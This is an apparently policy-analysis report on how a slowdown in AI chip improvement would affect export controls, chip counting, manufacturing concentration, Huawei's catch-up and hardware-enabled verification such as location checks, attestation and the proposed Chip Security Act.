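Defenders of controls answer that the gap depends on whether China can make its own advanced chips, which the United States and its allies also try to prevent. Moolenaar says their limits on chipmaking machines have kept Chinese companies from producing cutting-edge chips at scale, and he expects the American advantage to grow as those limits continue. The MATCH Act, another of the bills that McGuire expects to pass, would ban ASML from exporting any of its deep ultraviolet immersion machines to China, an older type than its extreme ultraviolet ones. A defender could add that AI chips, unlike the spinning machine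 that a skilled mechanic rebuilt from memory, can't be made without a factory full of specialised equipment.

Export controls on AI chips have been in force for four years, which is too short a time to show how well they would work if hardware progress slowed. The best chips improved very quickly in those years. Under a fixed limit, that would have widened the gap between the best chips and those allowed for export whether or not officials enforced the limit well, so the gap is poor evidence of how the controls would do in a slowdown.

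### From testing chips to counting them

Slow progress would make export policy depend much more on limiting the number of chips and less on limiting their quality. Limits on quality are fairly easy to enforce, because a laboratory can test a few chips from a shipment and the result holds for as long as the design exists. To enforce a limit on quantity, officials have to know how many chips a buyer has, including chips it rents and chips it has bought second-hand or smuggled. By the earlier figures, officials could miss only about a fifth as many chips in the slow case as in the fast one before a buyer could match 100,000 of the best chips.

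The United States is not close to having such a count. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out exactly how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, which means that nobody in government knows yet. He sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies, but the November rule still relies on them heavily. The licence requirement depends on what an exporter or data centre knows about its customers, although the rule also requires them to investigate who owns those customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a different agency has to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

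The SCALE Act would require regular estimates of how much AI hardware each restricted country has, separating Chinese from imported chips, and of how much its companies own or rent abroad. Small errors in those estimates could make the cap ineffective. If the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents, the 5% allowance would be one million, so a million smuggled H100s that officials failed to count would let a country have twice its allowance. Location checks could help, but only if they work on chips already sold.

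Quality limits would still be of some use in a slowdown. The table assumed that the fixed threshold started level with the best chip, but the real limits are already far below the best chips. If Nvidia's chips stopped improving now, Rubin would still have 8.8 times the TPP of the H200. An export limit at the H200's level would preserve that gap until Chinese factories could make chips better than the H200 in large numbers.

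## Whether a slowdown would spread or concentrate chip production

An export limit stops working once the restricted country can make better chips than the limit lets it buy, and authorities can count chips at the factory only while there are few factories to watch. Both controls therefore depend on how many manufacturers can make advanced AI chips. A hardware slowdown could reduce that number by making each improvement too expensive for most manufacturers, or increase it by giving those that are behind time to catch up.

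### Why rising costs leave fewer manufacturers

A manufacturer has to pay for a new process node years before it sells the first chip. When each node costs more than the last, some companies can no longer expect to earn the money back, so they stay at an older node. Their customers move to the remaining manufacturers, which then have more revenue and experience to put into the next node. Roughly two dozen companies made the most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory) around 2001, at the 130 nm node. By 7 nm, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies outside China still making them.

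The number of memory makers has fallen too, partly for a different reason. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. When demand was high, producers all built factories at once, and when the factories opened, the resulting glut bankrupted the weakest. A slowdown could cause a similar glut in AI chips, because owners who keep their chips for longer buy fewer replacements.

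TSMC would be hard to challenge in such a market. Its revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers came to about $64 billion in 2025, according to quarterly figures compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that TSMC has 85–95% of world capacity at those nodes, so at TSMC's prices, the capacity of all its rivals together was worth only $3 billion to $11 billion a year. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona alone.

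### Why a stalled leader lets followers catch up

If the leader's chips stop improving, a follower has a fixed target and can copy methods the leader has already proved. Customers have less reason to pay extra for the newest node. Software developers have time to make their programs work well on several companies' chips, so designs become more standard and buyers can switch more easily.

When hardware progress slows, a follower gets closer to the leader in performance even if it stays the same number of years behind. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia. If the lag stays at four years and the TPP of Nvidia's best chip grows 72% a year, as it did between the H100 and Rubin, Huawei's best chip would have about a ninth of the performance of Nvidia's. With growth of 20% a year, it would have about half.

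A slowdown strengthens one of the leader's advantages, which is that it has already paid for its factories and can undercut a newcomer that has to build new ones. That might deter a private company, but a government can cover a newcomer's losses. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Chinese manufacturers of less advanced chips could buy the machines they needed, and that their expansion led Western companies to invest less. It argues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would probably have become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips if the Netherlands had not blocked its purchase of an extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019. This is a counterfactual judgement, but it suggests that followers need access to machines as well as time.

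### How the cause of the slowdown matters

A physical limit on shrinking transistors would favour trailing manufacturers, because every manufacturer would eventually reach the same limit and the leader couldn't get past it by spending more. TSMC's 3 nm process used for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. If density stopped rising now, SMIC would be about one doubling behind, though it might stay there for many years without better chipmaking machines.

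Rising costs would concentrate production at the frontier but spread it among the companies just behind. One or two manufacturers would keep advancing, while those that had stopped competed with each other at an older node. Authorities could easily watch the frontier factories, but that would matter less if chips made at the older node were nearly as good. If the leader eventually decided that another node was not worth the money either, the followers could catch up, as they would if progress had reached a physical limit.

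A supply shock, such as a memory shortage or a war over Taiwan, reduces output without changing what engineers know how to make. At first, a shortage favours established companies. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with reliable demand, such as Apple, even when others would pay more. It also reports that buyers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. But a shortage also makes low-yield factories worth running. According to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026), the Chinese memory maker CXMT plans to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, although only 20–30% of its output works. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would make Samsung, Intel and SMIC far more important and set the frontier back.

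The recent slowdown in transistor density growth seems to come from both physical limits and rising costs. This combination would leave very few manufacturers at the frontier and a growing number not far behind, provided they can get the chipmaking machines.

### How far Huawei has caught up

Until 2025, Chinese chips were catching up even though Nvidia's were improving quickly. At 16-bit precision, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that believes export controls harm American companies, pointed to Chinese competitors at every layer of the industry and reported that analysts expected Huawei's chips to match the H100 at 60–70% of the cost.

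But much of that progress relied on foreign factories. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which were sold through intermediaries. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has about a third less TPP. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire saw this decline in Huawei's own roadmap as a sign that the company was struggling to make good chips at home.

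Defects are the likely reason. If they are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the 910C and 35% for dies of about 400 mm², the size Huawei chose for the 950. The smaller die nearly doubles the yield, but each chip has less silicon.

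The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The performance figures compare the Ascend 950 with Blackwell Ultra.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents produced | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit petaflops per chip | 2 | 13.5 |
| 4-bit teraflops per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | up to 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But the two companies' chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming an Ascend costs $20,000. Nvidia's Rubin, which performs 35 petaflops at 4-bit precision, widens the gap in performance per chip to 17.5-fold.

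Even Huawei's small share depends on supplies it can't easily replace. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory suited only to some tasks, and another 430,000 depend on imported high-bandwidth memory, mostly from a stockpile Chinese companies built up before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

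These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the Commerce Department's projection. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip will arrive three quarters early, though the company admits that supply can't keep up with demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster schedule and still projects that Huawei will be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

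*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers are nevertheless turning to domestic chips. They are doing so because of politics and restricted imports, not because Huawei has caught up. Software remains a problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

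In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and that Nvidia would still make about seven times as many even if its output had not grown since 2028. If Huawei then doubled its output every year, it would need almost three more years to catch up. A slowdown in chip performance alone would still let Nvidia make more chips, so Huawei would probably take longer.

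### Lithography and memory in China

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on a wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print the finest details in one exposure. SMIC can't buy them, so it reached 7 nm with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by splitting each pattern into several exposures, as CSIS explains. This takes longer and allows more errors. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yields at 7 nm below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and is testing a 5 nm process, also on DUV machines.

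*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) reports that China has begun to mass-produce its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the target of about five machines in 2026 with ASML's 130 a year. The target rises to about 20 in 2027. In June, the AI Futures Project forecast a median date of 2035 for a commercially viable Chinese machine that can make 7 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The July news of mass production may justify an earlier date, but nobody has yet shown that the new machines can make advanced chips reliably and in volume.

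Chinese EUV machines are much further away. The start-up Langdao Silex has shown a 15-watt light source and says it is three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Fifteen watts is far below what commercial production needs, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says he has yet to hear of a factory using an older type of lithography machine, which China announced a few years ago, for mass production.

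Memory is a rough example of what happens when the leading producers stall in one respect. CNAS reports that improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade. The industry outside China still has only three main companies, but China's CXMT now produces HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold. China would thus narrow the gap in memory, where density has stalled, but fall further behind in processors, which Nvidia is still improving.

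Stalled density is only part of the explanation. CXMT has faced somewhat weaker equipment controls than SMIC, and it can grow quickly because it starts from a small output. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron keep improving high-bandwidth memory in ways other than density, such as taller stacks.

### Whether a 12 nm chip could be good enough

Followers would have less need to catch up in manufacturing if a clever design could make up for an old process. *Defying Moore* looked at 12 nm because US restrictions on China apply to more advanced nodes. It first estimated how much AI work gains from smaller transistors by dividing running time into calculation, waiting for memory and other delays. For a typical language model, these take about 64%, 26% and 10% of the time. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes calculation about 14.5 times as fast and shortens the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but it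 does not make memory faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The whole job therefore runs only 2.9 times as fast, mainly because of memory. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a gain of only 1.45.

The researchers then designed a 12 nm chip specialised for AI and simulated it on six standard tests, including image recognition and language processing. Its circuits pass data directly to the circuits that need it, so it fetches less from memory than a GPU does. On average it was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, with at least three times the energy efficiency.

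This chip has not been built, so the comparison is between a simulation and Nvidia's published results for real hardware. Real chips often fall short of simulations. The comparison also covers only single chips, while frontier training uses tens of thousands. The design did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test most like today's large language models, because Nvidia used 8-bit numbers. The researchers say their chip could use them too, but it already fills the largest possible die. The H100 also dates from 2022, and Nvidia could build a specialised design at 3 nm, gaining from both the specialisation and the smaller process.

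The study is more relevant to a slowdown than to the present. It gives 18 months as a typical time to design a chip. While nodes improve quickly, chips made on a better process may overtake a specialised design soon after it goes on sale. If nodes stalled, the design would have years to earn back its cost. The design would still need four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's five. A country cut off from that memory would therefore gain much less from good 12 nm designs, so controls on memory might remain useful even if the process node mattered little.

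### More designers, the same factories

Nvidia's American rivals are also catching up. AMD has matched Nvidia at 16-bit precision, Google is quickly increasing its TPU output, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from companies such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027, which would leave more for other designers. A hardware slowdown would probably help these rivals, because customers who switched from Nvidia would have less reason to worry about missing a much better chip the next year.

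This kind of spread has little effect on governability. All four companies use TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm processes and its packaging, buy memory from the same few suppliers, and are subject to US law. Officials would have to persuade four designers instead of one to add a location check, but they could still count the chips at TSMC. Google and Amazon also install most of their chips in their own data centres, so fewer reach resellers.

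TSMC has to know who it is making chips for. Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC through a company called Sophgo, which ordered them under its own name. If there were more chip designers, TSMC would have more customers to check, and a front company might be harder to notice among many small customers.

### Why controls on machines last longer

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips because they are heavy, few, and hard to move, install and maintain. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and also makes nearly all immersion DUV machines. Owners depend on the manufacturer for servicing, so governments keep some control after the sale. A bill in Congress would stop ASML from selling machines to the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong or servicing the ones they have, according to Tom's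 Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

A slowdown would make controls on chipmaking machines less effective at limiting chip quality. A manufacturer that can't improve its process for ten years falls behind by a factor of 32 if density doubles every two years, but by a factor of less than six if it doubles every four. Machine controls also limit how many chips a country can make, and they would still do so if progress slowed. A smuggled chip adds only one chip to a country's stock, while a machine helps make new chips for as long as it runs. If export policy comes to depend on quantity more than quality, controls on machines will become more important relative to controls on chips.

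Slower progress would also make older chipmaking machines more valuable. If TSMC keeps advancing, chips that SMIC makes on DUV machines will soon be weak by comparison, but in a slowdown they would remain acceptable for years. Controls that cover only EUV machines would then miss much of the equipment that mattered. A slowdown would also help Chinese toolmakers catch up with ASML. A Chinese EUV machine finished around 2036 would be much worse than ASML's if ASML kept advancing quickly, but ASML would have lost its lead if it had stalled.

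If transistors stopped shrinking, manufacturers would put more effort into stacking circuits vertically, which existing controls barely cover. Huawei plans to use stacking in its AI chips from 2030, and to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 by stacking two layers of 5 nm-class circuits. China already has a large packaging industry and can still import most of the machines that join the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Stacking doesn't solve the problem of defects, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of two-layer chips with 800 mm² dies. Nvidia also plans to stack circuits in its chips from 2028, using a much denser process than Huawei's.

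Lithography is therefore the layer most likely to remain a point of control, perhaps into the mid-2030s for EUV. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more today, but that limit could loosen considerably by 2028 if CXMT meets its targets. TSMC's factories are the best place to count new chips as long as TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, but counting there would miss SMIC's chips. Control over lithography also depends on the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the machines that the United States does not. Their governments might be less willing to give up sales to China if a slowdown had already reduced demand for new machines elsewhere.

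## How fast verification can reach chips already in use

An authority can learn how many chips exist by counting them at TSMC's factories, but not where they end up or what their owners compute on them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could supply some of that information. A slowdown could cause years of delay for mechanisms that need new chips, but some of the simplest already work on chips from 2022, so how much a slowdown would hurt verification depends on what an authority wants to prove.

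### What each mechanism can prove

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals cover about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, so the server can work out how far away the chip could be:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

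A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or have a poor connection. The check can't identify the building the chip is in or the work it is doing, and it is only as reliable as the protection of the secret key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100, so the checks don't require a new chip.

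Attestation uses a similar key for a different purpose. The chip signs a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and a verifier compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's reference value. A match is good evidence that nobody has replaced the firmware, but it does not show whether the chip is training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. The owner would need workload attestation to show that, which is a signed record that an inspector could check against a declared training run. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although treaty verification would depend on it heavily.

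Under usage licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. In one design that Ansari describes, engineers would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would check the licence, count down a usage allowance and shut off essential circuits when the allowance ran out. The licence would prove that the chip had done no more work than the licensing authority allowed. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The design relies on the number of blocks for protection and has no single barrier against physical attack.

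A cheaper meter would use the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined adversary, because engineers built those counters for debugging and firmware can access them. It might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with a cooperative cloud company.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a separate "guarantee processor" that produces verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. It sits with the chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out, and disables the device if someone tries to break in. It could also count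 operations, check licences or enforce rules that its overseers agree on later. But all the instructions and data have to pass through this one component, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

Authorities can also learn a lot without touching the chip. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic to bill customers. Ansari reports that software trained on such records recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Power meters give a rougher picture. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation's power use can look much the same. No published study gives a rate of false alarms for power monitoring.

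The table sorts the mechanisms by what has to change before an owner can use them.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What has to change | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and network monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does, and whether it resembles training | Meters and records around the chip | In use at cloud companies, untested against evasion |
| Location check | The chip is within some distance of a server | Software or firmware | Demonstrated on the H100 |
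| Firmware attestation | The firmware is the manufacturer's own | Firmware, if the chip already has a suitable key | Available for Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips |
| Metering with existing counters | Roughly how many operations the chip has done | Firmware | Feasible soon with cooperative owners |
| flexHEG | The chip has followed agreed rules | A new module or server around the chip | Design stage |
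| Licences and meters inside the chip | The chip has not exceeded its allowance | A new chip | No working prototype |
| Workload attestation | The chip ran the declared job | Firmware at least, and probably a new chip for high assurance | Research |

The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG is a separate component, so a workshop could in principle add one, with its enclosure, to an old chip. But someone would have to take each server apart under supervision, and the enclosure would have to fit hardware that was not designed for one.

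The mechanisms that work on chips already in use can mostly show where a chip is and roughly how heavily it is being used. An authority that wants to know exactly what a chip computed, or to stop it, will probably have to wait for new hardware.

### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia has gone furthest with Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software for data centres. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to track power use, errors and overheating. A program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud. According to TechSpot, the operator's dashboard also shows where the GPUs physically are. The service has been generally available since May 2026, and Converge Digest reports that it is free for owners of Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

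Older chips get a weaker version. According to Nvidia's installation guide, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. It supports Hopper without attestation, so an H100 can report its condition, but Nvidia can't use this service to confirm cryptographically that the chip's firmware is genuine. The A100 is not on Converge Digest's list, although CoreWeave has rented some of its A100s out into 2029. Retrofits usually cover older products less well because manufacturers support their recent products best, and in a slowdown a larger share of the stock would be old.

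On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to install the software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 2% of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. That number could rise quickly, since Nvidia can refuse to supply companies that won't install the software.

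According to Converge Digest, Nvidia had earlier said that the software only reads data and contains no kill switch, back door or hardware tracking. Those limits make the software easier for customers to accept but less useful against a dishonest customer. A smuggler can also choose not to install it. Missing data is suspicious only if Nvidia knows which chips should be sending it, so even a good location check needs an accurate list of chips.

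### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require this kind of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and several House members introduced it in May 2025. They saw location checks as a way to catch smuggling that the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to investigate, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

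The bill gained support after prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the November requirement for overseas cloud companies makes it more believable.

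Supporters then attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The negotiated text came out on 8 December. It would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. At that point it was close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed it.

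Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill in June, would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among periodic inspections, written assurances from trusted American companies, location checks through a landmark server, and other methods that reliably reveal diversion. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Existing designs could therefore comply, and the pace of hardware progress would hardly affect the first stage.

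Better mechanisms would take longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on a similar March version of the bill, Rehman (2026) points out that they might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

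Huizenga's text would require a mechanism only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a chip that stays with its present foreign owner would not need one. A slowdown would leave more chips in that position. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they hurt American companies and if enough foreign chips without such mechanisms were on sale. If a slowdown helped Huawei catch up, Nvidia would have a stronger case for a waiver.

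### How long safeguarded chips take to dominate the stock

Suppose that from today every new AI chip carries a safeguard that older chips can't use.

Let *s* be the computing power sold per year at today's rate. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and every chip is still in use, the stock is:

existing stock = *s* ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.09 × *s*

The whole stock is thus equal to only about 13 months of sales at today's rate. (It is really a little smaller, because sales grew faster than this in 2023.) For safeguarded chips to make up 90% of the total, the industry has to sell nine times the existing stock, or about 9.8 × *s*. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year, the amount sold after *t* years is *s* × (*g*^*t* − 1) ÷ ln *g*. Setting this equal to 9.8 × *s* gives:

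years to reach 90% = ln(1 + 9.8 × ln *g*) ÷ ln *g*

If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry would need 2.5 years to sell 9.8 years' worth of chips at today's rate. If price-performance stopped improving but spending kept growing as before, sales of computing power would grow by 2.5 ÷ 1.49, or about 1.7-fold a year, and selling that many chips would take 3.5 years. If output stayed flat, the formula would no longer apply, but it would take the full 9.8 years.

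Retiring chips shortens the wait, because the oldest chips all lack the safeguard. The next table assumes that every chip is retired at the same age.

| Computing power sold per year, from now on | Years to 90%, no retirements | Years to 90%, chips last nine years | Years to 90%, chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grows 1.7-fold | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Stays flat | 9.8 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

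Retirements matter a great deal when sales are flat, but make almost no difference while sales grow quickly, because new chips soon outnumber the old ones. A slowdown would lengthen chips' working lives, so the nine-year column is probably the better guide to flat sales.

Growth in the total output of computing power therefore matters more than how fast chips improve. If Nvidia sold only today's Rubin chips for a decade but shipped 2.5 times as many each year, safeguarded chips would still make up 90% of the computing power in use within two and a half years. If chips doubled in speed each year but manufacturers sold half as many as the year before, total output would stay flat, and the wait would be as long as if neither had changed. Slower chip improvement alone delays a safeguard by about a year. The long delays come from a fall in spending, or from a shortage of memory, factories or electricity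 that stops output from growing.

The timing of chip generations affects when chips with a new security circuit first ship. A manufacturer would normally add the circuit when it redesigns the chip for other reasons, and it would redesign less often if each new design brought only small gains. A law could force an earlier revision, but that would require a new set of manufacturing masks and another round of testing.

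Starting late delays coverage much more when chip output is flat. By the longer estimate of Aarne and colleagues, on-chip metering needs four years of development and four more to spread. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, metering would reach 97% of chips in use by the end of those eight years. If sales go flat today and chips last nine years, it would reach only 46%, because chips sold without it during development would still make up much of the stock. Reaching 90% would take 8.1 years after development ends, or about 12 years from now.

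The model also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If companies that refused supplied 6% of new computing power, about Huawei's share of AI chips in 2025, the wait would rise from 2.5 to 3.4 years with fast growth. With flat sales and chips that last nine years, it would rise from 7.4 to 8.5 years. Waiting longer could not raise the share of computing power covered by verification above 94%.

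A rising share of safeguarded chips can also be misleading. In the fast case without retirements, every unprotected chip is still running when that share reaches 90%. The owners of those chips have less computing power relative to everyone else, but they can still do everything they could do before. That may be enough for a government that only wants to stay ahead, but a government that wants to prevent anyone from training a particular dangerous model needs the old chips to wear out or needs a way to reach them.

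### Security when designs change less often

Slow turnover has advantages for the people who design safeguards. Aarne and Petrie observe that chip companies compromise on security testing because they rush products out to stay ahead of competitors. Buyers can't easily notice the weaker testing. If a new chip offered only a small improvement, a company would lose less by delaying it for more tests, and independent reviewers could finish examining a design before its replacement arrived.

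They would also have fewer designs to examine. If a company releases a new chip every year and each stays in use for six years, six of its designs are in service at once. If it releases one every three years and each lasts nine years, only three are. Engineers could then concentrate on one security standard and its few variants. That would suit the open-source projects that Aarne and Petrie recommend, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which have small budgets and can't easily keep up with yearly product cycles.

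Attackers would also have more time. A weakness in firmware can often be fixed with an update, but one in the silicon or the enclosure stays until the chip leaves service. If engineers found a permanent flaw in every chip sold so far and corrected it in new ones, the same turnover figures imply that flawed chips would fall to 10% of the stock in 2.5 years with fast growth, but in 7.4 years with flat sales and nine-year lives. With fewer designs in use, a single flaw would also affect a larger share of the stock.

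The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the Chip Security Act for a related reason. American companies, agencies and allies use the same chips that Nvidia exports, so a faulty mechanism could reveal their locations or let an attacker disrupt their systems. The argument is stronger against mechanisms that can disable a chip than against those that only report. A slowdown would also strengthen it, because a badly designed mechanism would stay in hospitals, banks and military systems longer.

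On balance, careful design seems to matter more when chips are replaced slowly. An authority that expected a slowdown would do well to test safeguards for longer, make as much of them updatable as it safely could, and keep the hardware simple. A separate guarantee processor might help, because a technician could replace it without scrapping the far more expensive chip beside it.

### Waiting, retrofitting, buying back and registering

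Waiting for old chips to go out of use requires nothing from an authority and works reasonably well while chip production grows. In a slowdown, an authority has more reason to act on old chips directly.

Retrofitting saves the most time when output is flat. If owners added an adequate safeguard to half of the existing stock and no chips retired, safeguarded chips would make up 90% of the stock in 4.4 years, compared with 9.8 years without the retrofit. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the same retrofit would shorten the wait only from 2.5 years to 1.8. Retrofitting is also better value when a chip has more years of use left. If it cost $1,000 per chip, an invented but not unreasonable figure, it would add about 14% to the running cost of an H100 with two years left and about 6% to that of one with five.

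Which retrofit is adequate depends on its purpose. Software is enough to check an H100's location. Outside monitoring works on chips of any age, and a slowdown would help it by keeping large training runs easy to spot. Retrofitting a chip so that it cannot exceed a limit is much harder, because the owner controls everything outside the silicon.

Honest owners would install a retrofit if a law, a supplier or a lender required it, but owners of smuggled chips would not. A manufacturer still has some influence over those owners because it can limit software updates and repairs to registered chips. It loses this influence when it stops supporting an old design.

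A buy-back would remove chips that engineers can't retrofit. At second-hand prices in March 2026, a million V100s would have cost about $60 million, a million of the smaller A100s $1.9 billion, and a million H100s $18.5 billion. The H100s would have cost more in practice, because a buyer that large would drive up the price. Old chips keep more of their value in a slowdown, so a buy-back becomes more expensive just when it would be most useful. The owners who worry governments most are also the least likely to sell, because they did not acquire their chips for the resale value. A buy-back makes most sense for chips that are cheap, numerous and no longer supported, before they are scattered among small buyers.

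Registration is the cheapest approach and works for every chip. A register can't show what a chip is doing, but it gives inspectors something to check. Suppose that an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips will find at least one missing with this probability:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The selection has to be random and the notice short, as Rehman argues, because otherwise the owner could borrow chips for the day. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of each one, but would not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

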